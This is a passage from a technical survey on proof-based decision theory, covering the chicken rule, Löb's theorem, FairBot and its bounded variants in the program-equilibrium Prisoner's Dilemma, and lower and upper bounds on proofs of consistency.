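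Step 1 can change what the agent does even though the agent never carries it out, because PA cannot prove that it is never carried out. PA can never prove that a sentence has no proof, so it cannot rule out that step 1 will make the agent take the $10, or the $5. Because PA cannot rule out any action, it proves only one payoff for each.

Slepnev's agent gives up if some action has no provable payoff. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) describes an agent that needs only lower bounds on payoffs. It searches up to a time limit for theorems of the form "this action yields at least u", and takes the action with the highest proved minimum. The minimum for the action it takes must be correct, because PA is sound. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search proves that taking the closed box alone yields at least 1,000,000. The agent must then receive at least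 that much, which is possible only if it takes that box alone.

### Chicken without an oracle

No computer program can do what a halting oracle does, but in March 2012 Slepnev proposed a two-stage search that an ordinary program could, in principle, carry out. In the first stage, the agent searches until it has proved a payoff for every action. Let L be the length of the longest proof it used. In the second stage, it searches all proofs shorter than f(L), where f grows very fast, for example f(L) = 10^L. If it finds a proof that it does not take some action, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest payoff proved in the first stage.

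Suppose the agent's first stage finds a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields 0. L is probably greater than the length of the world program, because the proof has to describe that program. Since the world is so simple, the genuine proof that taking the $10 yields 10 is then far shorter than 10^L. Together, the two proofs show that the agent does not take the $10, and the combined proof is still shorter than 10^L. The second stage would find this combined proof and the agent would take the $10, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The first stage therefore finds no spurious proof.

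The argument fails if the world program makes the genuine proofs exponentially longer than the spurious ones, as it might when one of its branches contains a long computation. The search is also infeasible in practice. Even if L were only 100 symbols, the second stage would have to go through all strings of up to 10^100 symbols.

More than a decade after Nesov, someone who had not heard of the chicken rule rediscovered it, starting from a device that J. Barkley Rosser used in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Rosser's device depends on which of two proofs comes first. For each action, the agent checks proofs in order of length. If it finds a proof that it does not take the action, it takes the action at once. If it finds a proof of a payoff, it records the payoff, finishes checking proofs of that length, and moves on to the next action.

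This version needs no oracle. If the shortest proof of a payoff for some action has n symbols, PA has no proof of n symbols or fewer that the agent does not take the action. The agent therefore cannot reach a spurious payoff by first refuting the action. This guarantee is weaker than that of the two-stage search, because it does not exclude a spurious proof that skips the refutation and is shorter than the genuine one. Slepnev's second stage rules out such proofs by searching much further.

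### Searching from the best payoff down

An agent can sometimes do without the rule, because the order in which it considers payoffs gives the same protection. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that starts with the best possible outcome and checks, for each policy in turn, whether PA proves that the policy leads to that outcome. The agent adopts the first policy that passes, and if none does, it moves on to the next best outcome.

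One application is a case of blackmail. A researcher who has the agent's original source code can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent's best outcome is to lose nothing. PA proves that refusing leads to this outcome, because the researcher's prediction is based on the same algorithm the agent uses to choose. PA does not prove that paying leads to it, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. The agent therefore refuses, and the researcher never releases the virus.

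This agent implicitly contains the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent does not adopt some policy, it would also prove that adopting the policy leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false "if" part. The agent would then adopt that policy, or another one that it had proved leads to the best outcome.

Provability logic makes it possible to check such claims with a few lines of algebra. It is a logic in which □ obeys the rules that provability in PA obeys, and a program can always decide whether one of its closed formulas is true. Benja Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, uses a world that returns 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this yields 10. If not, it takes action 2. Let a be "the agent takes action 1" and u be "the payoff is 10". The two programs then become two equivalences:

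- The agent: a ↔ □(a → u)
- The world: u ↔ a

Substituting the second into the first gives a ↔ □(a → a). Every system proves a → a, so a is true and the agent gets 10.

In this example PA also proves that action 2 yields 10, because it proves that the agent does not take action 2. This spurious theorem does no harm, since the agent has already found the best payoff. Now suppose the agent checks action 2 first, and let b be "the agent takes action 2". Action 2 yields 5, so b → u amounts to ¬b. The agent's program becomes b ↔ □¬b, so it takes action 2 if and only if PA proves that it doesn't. The program therefore follows the chicken rule without including it explicitly. The agent again takes action 1, but this time PA cannot prove that it does.

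*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, under the username cousin_it, 2017) covers any finite number of actions and outcomes. The agent lists every pair in which the action provably implies the outcome, then takes the action paired with the best outcome. Because provability logic is decidable, an ordinary program can calculate what such an agent would do, even though the agent consults an oracle.

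These agents can still choose the worse action when the payoff depends on what PA proves about them. Suppose action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields 0. An agent that always took action 1 would get 10, because PA would not prove the false statement that it doesn't. But an agent that searches from the highest payoff down takes action 2.

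This again follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that action 1 yields 0. The agent can always prove that action 2 yields 5, so it would take action 1 only after proving that action 1 yields 5 or 10. The two theorems about action 1 would together imply that the agent does not take it, and action 1 would indeed yield 0. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that action 1 yields 0. The argument would not apply to an agent that used a stronger formal system, but someone could adapt the problem to that system.

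### Why the first payoff tried decides the outcome

Benson-Tilsen asked which search orders are safe and answered the question completely for a simple class of agents. Each agent chooses from finitely many actions, and its payoff depends only on the action it takes. PA can prove the true payoff of each action. The agent has a halting oracle and, for each action, a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order. It goes down the list and stores the first payoff that PA proves for that action. Then it takes the action with the highest stored payoff, breaking ties by a fixed rule.

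Let u_i be the true payoff of action i, and f_i the first payoff on its list. The agent always stores one of these two. PA proves that action i implies u_i, so the agent can store a different payoff only if PA also proves that action i implies that one. Since an action can't have two payoffs, PA could then prove that the agent doesn't take action i. PA could therefore prove that action i implies any payoff on the list, and the agent would store the first, f_i.

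The agent's choice therefore depends only on the numbers u_i and f_i. Benson-Tilsen says that action k dominates action i if both u_k and f_k are greater than f_i, with ties settled by the agent's rule. The theorem is that the agent takes the one action that dominates every better action and is not dominated by any worse one.

In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and ties go to the $10. If the agent tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill, taking the $5 dominates taking the $10, and the agent takes the $5. The agent always stores 5 as the payoff for the $5 bill. For the $10 bill, it stores 0 if PA proves A≠10, and 10 otherwise. So it declines the $10 exactly when PA proves that it does, and by Löb's theorem PA proves this. If the agent had tried 10 first for the $10 bill, it would have stored 10 in either case and made the right choice.

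A designer may know the possible actions and payoffs but not which action leads to which payoff. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the agent is then sure to get the best payoff only if, for every action, it first tries a payoff at least as high as any that is possible. Let i be the action whose first-tried payoff, f_i, is lowest, and suppose some possible payoff y is higher than f_i. If another action's true payoff is y, that action dominates i, and the agent never takes i, whatever i's true payoff.

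Trying the highest payoff first is another form of the chicken rule, because an agent that proved it would not take an action would store the highest payoff for that action. Benson-Tilsen therefore describes playing chicken as the only way to win. This is right if payoffs have no upper limit, but ties allow a small exception when the list of payoffs is finite. For example, if the payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 and ties go to the second of two actions, an agent can start with 10 for the first action and 5 for the second, and still always get the best payoff.

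### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the chicken rule, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. An agent would ordinarily benefit from being able to predict itself, but this one is designed to prevent PA from proving which actions it will reject. The theorem partly answers this objection, since an agent that can find out everything PA proves seems to need some such handicap to choose reliably. Benson-Tilsen calls this "small evidence" and takes it as a reason to study agents that do not know all the consequences of their beliefs. The handicap is also limited, because someone who accepts that PA is consistent can often work out what the agent will do, and the agent can still prove what each of its actions leads to.

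An agent that can edit its own program might also delete the rule. The agent never carries out the rule, but removing it changes what PA can prove about the agent, and so may bring back the spurious proofs. The agent cannot prove in PA that it never carries out the rule, so it cannot use that fact to justify the deletion. It might have other reasons to delete the rule, and Benson-Tilsen leaves the question open. An agent that searches from the best payoff down has no separate rule to delete, though it could still change its search order. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents preserve their own design. Its results are for agents that maximise expected utility, which avoid some of the obstacles that Löb's theorem creates for agents that rely on proof.

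The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework for assigning probabilities to sentences, this may only raise the action's probability from zero to something infinitely small. Demski and Garrabrant consider a more practical version, in which an agent that becomes too sure of its action takes a different one. The agent then learns what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action routinely.

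Even an agent that proves the correct payoff for every action can do badly against someone who exploits its ability to predict them. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person knows that the agent can predict people perfectly, so they write 9. The agent foresees this, proves that 1 is the best reply, and collects $1.

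## Cooperation between programs that search for proofs about each other

The person who writes 9 in Slepnev's game wins because only one player can predict the other. If both players are programs that can read each other's code, neither has that advantage, and each can base its choice on what it proves about its opponent.

Researchers have mostly studied this situation through the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose, once and without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who know nothing about each other's reasoning will both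 defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

In the program version, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A pair of programs is a program equilibrium, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium, but the program version also has other equilibria.

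R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program, now known as CliqueBot, get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

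*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) objects that this kind of cooperation is brittle. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages defect against each other, even though they follow the same rule. Judging opponents by what they do would be better. A program could run its opponent and copy its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

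### FairBot against itself

Vladimir Slepnev devised FairBot, a program that searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. Because PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Predicting what two FairBots do when they meet is harder. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so a proof of cooperation seems to need a proof about a proof about a proof, without end. Since every proof is finite, many people would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Mutual defection would also be consistent, because if neither FairBot cooperates, there is no proof that either does.

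Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate, using a proof they credit to Slepnev. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A, directly from the two programs' code.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. PA therefore proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Together, these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
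4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

The proof avoids the regress because it doesn't have to describe what either search finds. It uses only the general fact that any proof of mutual cooperation would cause mutual cooperation. Since this fact is provable, Löb's theorem implies that mutual cooperation is provable too.

The same theorem made an agent take the $5 in the 5-and-10 problem. Here the self-fulfilling proof has a good result, because FairBot cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates. By the same reasoning, a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects would defect against itself.

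The argument works for any two programs that satisfy step 1, in any programming language. Barasz and colleagues note that the programs can use different formal systems, provided that the systems share a core that can carry out the argument. One FairBot's system could include the axiom that PA is consistent and the other's the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and they would still cooperate.

Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. Each player gets 3, and a player who switched to a program that defected would get only 1, because FairBot would defect too. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 4. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault and propose PrudentBot, which avoids it by also checking how the opponent acts against a program that always defects.

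### Why a length limit needs a new theorem

FairBot in this form would need a halting oracle, so nobody could run it. FairBot(k), which some papers call DupocBot, checks only proofs of up to k symbols. It always finishes, but Löb's theorem no longer applies to it directly.

Barasz and colleagues wrote that their results would carry over with suitable limits, and that logicians already knew bounded versions of Löb's theorem. Andrew Critch was less sure. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalled hearing many people predict this kind of cooperation but never seeing a satisfactory proof, and remarked that some things are hard to write up because they are false.

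Simply replacing □ with □_k in Löb's theorem makes it false. For any particular k, PA proves "if 0 = 1 has a proof of at most k symbols, then 0 = 1", because it can check every candidate and confirm that none is such a proof. The modified theorem would then imply that PA proves 0 = 1, which it does not.

PA cannot prove this statement about 0 = 1 for all k at once, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. A usable bounded theorem therefore has to start from a single proof that covers every k. Such a proof stays short as k grows, while a proof that checks every candidate becomes enormous.

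### The bounded theorem and its proof

Critch (2016) proved a theorem of this kind about a formula p(k), such as "FairBot(k) cooperates with itself", and three functions of proof length.

E is a function such that if a sentence φ has a proof of n symbols, PA can prove in at most E(n) symbols that such a proof exists. PA must also be able to prove this general fact about itself: □_n φ → □_E(n) □_n φ.

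The function f(k) limits the length of the proofs that would make p(k) true, and it must eventually exceed E(c · log k) for every constant c. The logarithm appears because writing k in binary takes about log k symbols, so turning a general proof about all k into a proof about one particular k adds only about that many symbols.

The theorem is that if PA proves

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k above some k₁,

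then there is a threshold k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k above k̂.

The proof uses a third function, g(k), which must grow faster than any constant multiple of log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). For example, if E(n) is a power of n and f(k) = k, then g(k) = (log k)² works. PA proves each of the following steps as a single statement about all sufficiently large k.

1. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a formula ψ(k) such that ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)). In words, ψ(k) is "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
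2. Suppose that ψ(k) does have such a proof. Combining it with step 1 gives a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k), which is longer only by some multiple of log k.
3. By the property of E, there is also a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k) with at most E(g(k)) symbols.
4. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of p(k). Its length is about g(k) + E(g(k)) plus a multiple of log k, which is less than f(k).
5. So □_f(k) p(k) holds, and by the theorem's premise p(k) is true.
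6. Steps 2 to 5 have established □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k). By step 1, this is equivalent to ψ(k), so PA has proved ψ(k) for all large k.
7. That proof has a fixed length. Adapting it to one particular k adds only a multiple of log k, so for large k the result has fewer than g(k) symbols. PA can verify this, and so it proves □_g(k) ψ(k).
8. Steps 6 and 7 together give p(k).

Without the subscripts, this is the usual proof of Löb's theorem. The new work is tracking the lengths, especially in steps 4 and 7, because step 4 requires g to be small and step 7 requires it to be large. The condition on f guarantees that some g satisfies both requirements.

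To apply the theorem to FairBot(k), let p(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. PA can prove this implication for every k with a single short proof based on the program's code. The theorem then implies that two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate for all large k, as long as k eventually exceeds E(c · log k).

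The result is also an extreme case of a short proof settling a long computation. If its alphabet has thirty symbols, FairBot(k) may have to search about 30^k strings. The proof that the search will succeed needs only a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of log k, and FairBot(k) can find this proof itself. If k is too small, the search fails and both programs defect. k must at least exceed the length of the sentence "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)", since every proof contains the sentence it proves.

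### Cooperation between different programs

Two programs with different code and different limits can cooperate in the same way, but a fixed limit may be too small if the opponent's source code is long. Suppose one program can search proofs of up to a million symbols, and its opponent's source code is two million symbols long. If the proof has to include that code, it won't fit within the limit, however cooperative the opponent is.

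Critch therefore lets the limit on proof length grow with the opponent's length. A program with parameter k is G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code. The function G increases fast enough to leave room for reasoning about proofs of that size.

Critch's second theorem is about two families of G-fair programs, A and B, each with one program per parameter value. It says that there is a number r such that A with parameter m and B with parameter n cooperate whenever m and n are both above r. The parameters may be very different, and the families may have nothing in common apart from being G-fair.

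A program is G-fair if it cooperates whenever a suitable proof exists, so a program that always cooperates is G-fair. To be unexploitable, a program must also refuse to cooperate without a proof, as FairBot(k) does.

### From assumptions to a checked proof

Critch's results depend on assumptions about the formal system, and for several years nobody had verified all of them for a particular system. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) lists four. The system must be able to express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations. It must also be able to verify a proof of n symbols with a proof whose length is only proportional to n.

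Duclaux and colleagues worked in PA with two extra constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. They counted every symbol in a proof and wrote numbers in binary. They proved the bounded Löb theorem for this system, with f(k) = k, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The first two assumptions hold by construction, and the proof does not use abbreviations.

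They replaced the fourth assumption with a weaker statement that they could prove, which is that the work of verifying a proof of n symbols grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. Under this bound, doubling the length of a proof could multiply the work by 65,536. The bound is still strong enough because the argument requires verifying only proofs whose length is about a power of log k, and k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k.

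The formalization has about 159,000 lines of Lean and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Proving the degree-16 bound took 96,000 of those lines. The work took about two months. Humans designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks the proofs, so a reader only needs to check that the statements mean what they should, which depends on ten basic definitions.

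An earlier Lean project had formalized the agents of Barasz and colleagues, but without limits on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues also studied how twelve programs behave against one another and against themselves, and settled 69 of the 78 pairings. The other nine depend on whether a program can find a short enough proof that another program's search fails.

### A program that always defects

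The formal work also uncovered a mistake in the literature. In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had described a program called DIMCID, short for "defect if my cooperation implies your defection". It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that if it cooperates, the opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

DIMCID's rule seems like a sensible way to avoid being exploited. A program that always cooperates would never defect in response to DIMCID's cooperation, so the three authors stated that DIMCID cooperates with it. But Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k, DIMCID defects against every program, including one that always cooperates.

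Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof of ¬p → q, which is equivalent to "p or q". Any proof of p becomes a proof of "p or q" with one more line. So if p has a short enough proof, DIMCID finds a proof of "p or q" and defects, which makes p true. By the bounded Löb theorem, p therefore has a proof when k is large, whatever the opponent does.

DIMCID fails for the same reason as the agent in the 5-and-10 problem: the proof it finds is spurious.

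CIMCIC, a program with a very similar rule, does work. It cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. It cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, and no opponent can exploit it. When CIMCIC finds its proof, it cooperates, so the opponent must cooperate too. DIMCID defects when it finds its proof, which makes the "if" part of the proved statement false, so the statement is true whatever the opponent does.

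### How large does k have to be?

The theorems of Critch and of Duclaux and colleagues show that there is a threshold value of k at which FairBot(k) starts to cooperate with itself, but neither paper calculates it. In several places, Duclaux and colleagues rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists but gives no information about its length.

The degree-16 bound suggests that this argument is far from a practical result. Even if every other constant were 1, the argument would require k to exceed (log₂ k)^16, which holds permanently only once k reaches about 3 × 10^32. Searching all strings of that length is infeasible. The real threshold may be far lower, because the bound is only an upper limit on the work needed to verify proofs.

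Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, presents the size of the threshold as an open problem. If a formal system has a k-symbol proof of □P → P, then by Löb's theorem it also proves P. Levine asks for the smallest bound on the length of the shortest proof of P, in terms of only k and the length of P. Levine writes that an explicit polynomial bound for a standard system would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

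Levine also suggests smaller first steps. One is to choose a specific formal system and calculate a threshold above which two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate. Another is to run a bounded proof search in a weak system for two particular programs and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for many pairs could show whether the threshold grows polynomially with program length.

While checking this problem in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the proof in Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). According to Levine, the model also proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis later that month. Levine writes that anyone calculating a threshold must first establish the "internal domination" that the theorem requires.

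This most likely refers to the comparison of lengths in step 4 of the proof. PA has to carry out that step, so it must be able to prove that f(k) outgrows E(c · log k), and it is not enough for this to be true.

An example shows why PA must be able to prove that f grows fast enough. Let p(k) be the sentence "no number up to k codes a PA proof of 0 = 1". Define f(k) as k if p(k) is true, and as 0 if it is false. Because PA is consistent, f(k) always equals k, which grows fast enough. PA also proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, because either p(k) is true, or f(k) is 0 and no proof has 0 symbols. If the growth condition only had to be true, the theorem would imply that PA proves that p(k) holds for all large k, and therefore proves its own consistency, which is impossible. The theorem does not apply because PA cannot rule out that f(k) drops to 0.

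This problem does not affect FairBot(k), because its limit is k, and PA can easily prove that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised a different objection. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers and also of "non-standard" systems, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. Stevens worried that the threshold k̂ might be one of these extra numbers. If it were, no real program could reach it, so two FairBots would never find their proof in practice.

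But the theorem states, outside PA, that there is an ordinary number k̂ for which PA proves p(k) whenever k > k̂. Since PA is sound, p(k) is true for every ordinary number k above k̂, including the limits of real programs that exceed k̂. The practical part of Stevens's worry remains, because k̂ could still be far too large for any computer.

### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

James Payor found a simpler way to prove that programs of this kind cooperate. Payor's lemma is that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. To use it, let x be "both programs cooperate", and let each program cooperate if it proves □x → x, which means that if mutual cooperation is provable, it will happen. If PA proves □x → x, both programs find the proof and cooperate, so the lemma's premise holds and PA proves that both cooperate.

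The proof of the lemma takes four steps:

1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well. Anyone with a proof of x can therefore add a line and get a proof of □x → x. PA can verify this, so it proves □x → □(□x → x).
2. Combining this with the premise gives □x → x.
3. PA has now proved □x → x. It can also prove that it has done so, which gives □(□x → x).
4. By the premise, x is true.

The argument doesn't need a self-referential sentence like ψ(k). It also doesn't need to show that if x has a proof, then the existence of that proof is provable, a step that took Duclaux and colleagues 96,000 lines.

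Without limits on proof length, programs that use Payor's condition behave exactly like FairBot. The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* notes this and asks whether every unexploitable program that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. A reply gives the counterexample of a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. This program is also unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but PrudentBot defects against it and cooperates with FairBot.

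The equivalence can fail when the proofs have length limits. Suppose each program searches for a proof of □_b x → x that is at most *a* symbols long, where *b* is another fixed limit. The proof of cooperation is then very simple. If *x* has a proof of at most *b* symbols, adding one line gives a proof of □_b x → x, which the programs will find as long as *a* is slightly larger than *b*. PA can prove this in a few steps, and if that proof also fits within *a* symbols, both programs cooperate.

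Now suppose the opponent always defects. Then x is false, so it has no proof of any length, which makes the conditional □_b x → x true. PA can prove this conditional by checking every string of up to b symbols, and there may be much shorter proofs. If one of them fits within a symbols, the program will find it and cooperate with a defector. For the program to be safe, a must be large enough to allow cooperation but too small to fit a proof that a search up to b symbols fails.

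### Simulating the opponent

Programs can also cooperate without proofs if they have a way to stop simulating each other. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability. It works as follows:

1. With probability ε, cooperate immediately.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy what it does.

When two of these programs meet, each usually simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a simulation. The program that was simulating it copies that action, and so does every program further up the chain. Both players therefore cooperate with probability 1. If ε is 1%, the chain contains 100 programs on average and has more than 1,000 only about once in 23,000 runs.

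Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with a defector with probability ε. If ε is 1%, a program that always defects averages 1.03 against it, much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. With these payoffs, defecting scores higher only if ε is greater than two thirds.

Oesterheld shows that an ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with an ordinary FairBot. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot, so PA can prove that it cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot in turn cooperates if PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot does. PA can therefore prove that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates if its cooperation is provable, and by Löb's theorem PA then proves that it cooperates. Cooperation with CIMCIC doesn't require Löb's theorem, because CIMCIC only needs to prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, which follows directly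 from the opponent's code.

Players who submit different kinds of program can therefore cooperate without agreeing on a method beforehand. The exception is CliqueBot, which defects against all the others.

Levine reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust than arguments based on Löb's theorem, and less "mind-bending". Simulation also requires far less computation when the opponent's program is fast, but it takes at least as long as the program being simulated. An ε-grounded program with ε at 1% playing against FairBot(k) would have to run FairBot's entire proof search 99% of the time.

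With three players, the original method often fails to finish. If each program has to simulate both of the others, each simulation can start two more, and their number tends to grow faster than the random stops can reduce it. With ε at 1%, the process would end only about 1% of the time. In 2025, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer addressed this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that all simulations at a given depth stop together. They also showed that without shared random numbers, simulation alone cannot achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

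## Proving that a proof search fails

Löb's theorem lets a program predict that a proof search will succeed, but programs often have to predict that a search will fail. Every program that searches for a proof has a default action, which it takes only if it finds nothing. To prove that an opponent will take its default action, a program needs a failure certificate, which is a proof that the opponent's search finds nothing.

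Sometimes a program needs such a certificate for its own search. Duclaux and colleagues include a program called DBot, which runs its opponent against DefectBot, a program that always defects, and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot(k). But FairBot(k) cooperates only if it can prove that DBot will, which requires proving that its own search finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

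An outsider can see that a search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates will fail, because DefectBot never cooperates and the formal system is sound. The system cannot prove its own soundness, so a proof of this failure within the system needs another method, such as checking every candidate proof. Whether FairBot(k) can use such a proof depends on how short it can be.

### AntiBot

AntiBot(k), which plays against a copy of itself, shows that a certificate does not always fit within the limit of the search it describes. It works as follows:

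1. Search for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot(k) defects.
2. If there is one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate, and the formal system would have proved a false sentence. Since the system is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects. The sentence "AntiBot(k) defects" is therefore true, but all its proofs are longer than k symbols.

AntiBot defects exactly when its search fails, so adding a few lines to a failure certificate turns it into a proof that AntiBot defects. That proof must be longer than any proof the search covers. Therefore, no general method can certify every failed search within that search's limit.

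The certificate may still be much shorter than a record of the search. For AntiBot(100), a certificate of a few thousand symbols would be tiny by comparison, but a program limited to 100 symbols could not find it.

### How long a proof of consistency has to be

Con_S(n) is the sentence "system S has no proof of at most n symbols that ends in a contradiction". A proof that a search through all S-proofs of up to k symbols fails can be turned, with little extra work, into a proof of Con_S(n) for some n slightly below k. This works because anything follows from a contradiction, so if S had a proof of a contradiction in n symbols, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of the sentence being searched for, within the k-symbol limit.

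S can also prove that a proof search fails when it can easily refute the sentence being searched for. For example, S has a short proof that DefectBot defects, which would give a contradiction if combined with a proof that DefectBot cooperates. So once S has proved Con_S(n) for some n slightly above k, it can quickly conclude that FairBot(k) finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

The direct way to prove Con_S(n) is to check every candidate proof, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with n (*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, 2017). In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that, for some constant ε > 0, every proof of Con_S(n) in S has at least n^ε symbols. According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016), Friedman also asked whether S has proofs of Con_S(n) whose length is only polynomial in n. Pudlák showed in 1986 that such proofs exist for a large class of systems,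 including PA.

The lower bound comes from a sentence that means "I have no proof of at most k symbols", which is essentially what "AntiBot(k) defects" means. The argument is easy to follow for AntiBot:

1. Suppose AntiBot's search finds a proof that AntiBot defects. S can verify that proof, and so prove that AntiBot cooperates, in a number of symbols polynomial in k.
2. The two proofs together give a contradiction of at most p(k) symbols, where p is some polynomial.
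3. Con_S(p(k)) rules this out. S can therefore get from Con_S(p(k)) to "AntiBot(k) defects" in a few lines.
4. "AntiBot(k) defects" has no proof of k symbols or fewer, so every proof of Con_S(p(k)) needs almost k symbols or more.

If n = p(k), then k is roughly a fixed root of n, which gives the bound n^ε. With the degree-16 bound that Duclaux and colleagues proved for verifying proofs, ε is about 1/16. A forum discussion, *Some comments*, uses similar reasoning for a program that does the opposite of what it proves. That argument replays the program's whole run instead of verifying only the proof found, so it requires assuming consistency up to an exponentially larger length.

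Pudlák later raised the lower bound to about n/log² n for proof systems with a rule for naming an object once its existence has been proved.

Even a proof length of n^ε is large compared with Con_S(n), which has only about log n symbols when n is written in binary. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from the n^ε lower bound. If S proved its own consistency, it would have a single proof that Con_S(n) holds for every n. Substituting a particular n would add only about log n symbols, so for large n the resulting proof of Con_S(n) would be shorter than the lower bound allows.

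The polynomial upper bound depends on proving consistency without examining every candidate proof. Logicians usually show that a system is consistent by defining truth for its sentences, checking that the axioms are true and that each rule preserves truth, and concluding that no proof ends in a contradiction. S cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can for those that appear in a proof of n symbols, because their complexity is limited. Pudlák showed that the definition and the argument based on it need only polynomially many symbols.

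*Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) reports that a program can write out these proofs in polynomial time. An agent that knows the method therefore doesn't have to search for its certificate if its limit on proof length is high enough.

### Why the exact length matters

FairBot(k) can use only certificates of at most k symbols. A polynomial upper bound such as n² would guarantee only a certificate of about k² symbols, which could be too long. The lower bound doesn't rule out a usable certificate, because n^ε is much smaller than n when ε is small, and even n/log² n is below n.

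Pudlák proved a linear upper bound, but only for systems that have finitely many axioms and the rule for naming objects. The bound doesn't cover PA, which has an induction axiom for every formula and so has infinitely many axioms. Even a linear bound might not be enough. If the shortest proof of Con_S(n) had 2n symbols, the certificate would be about twice as long as FairBot(k) allows.

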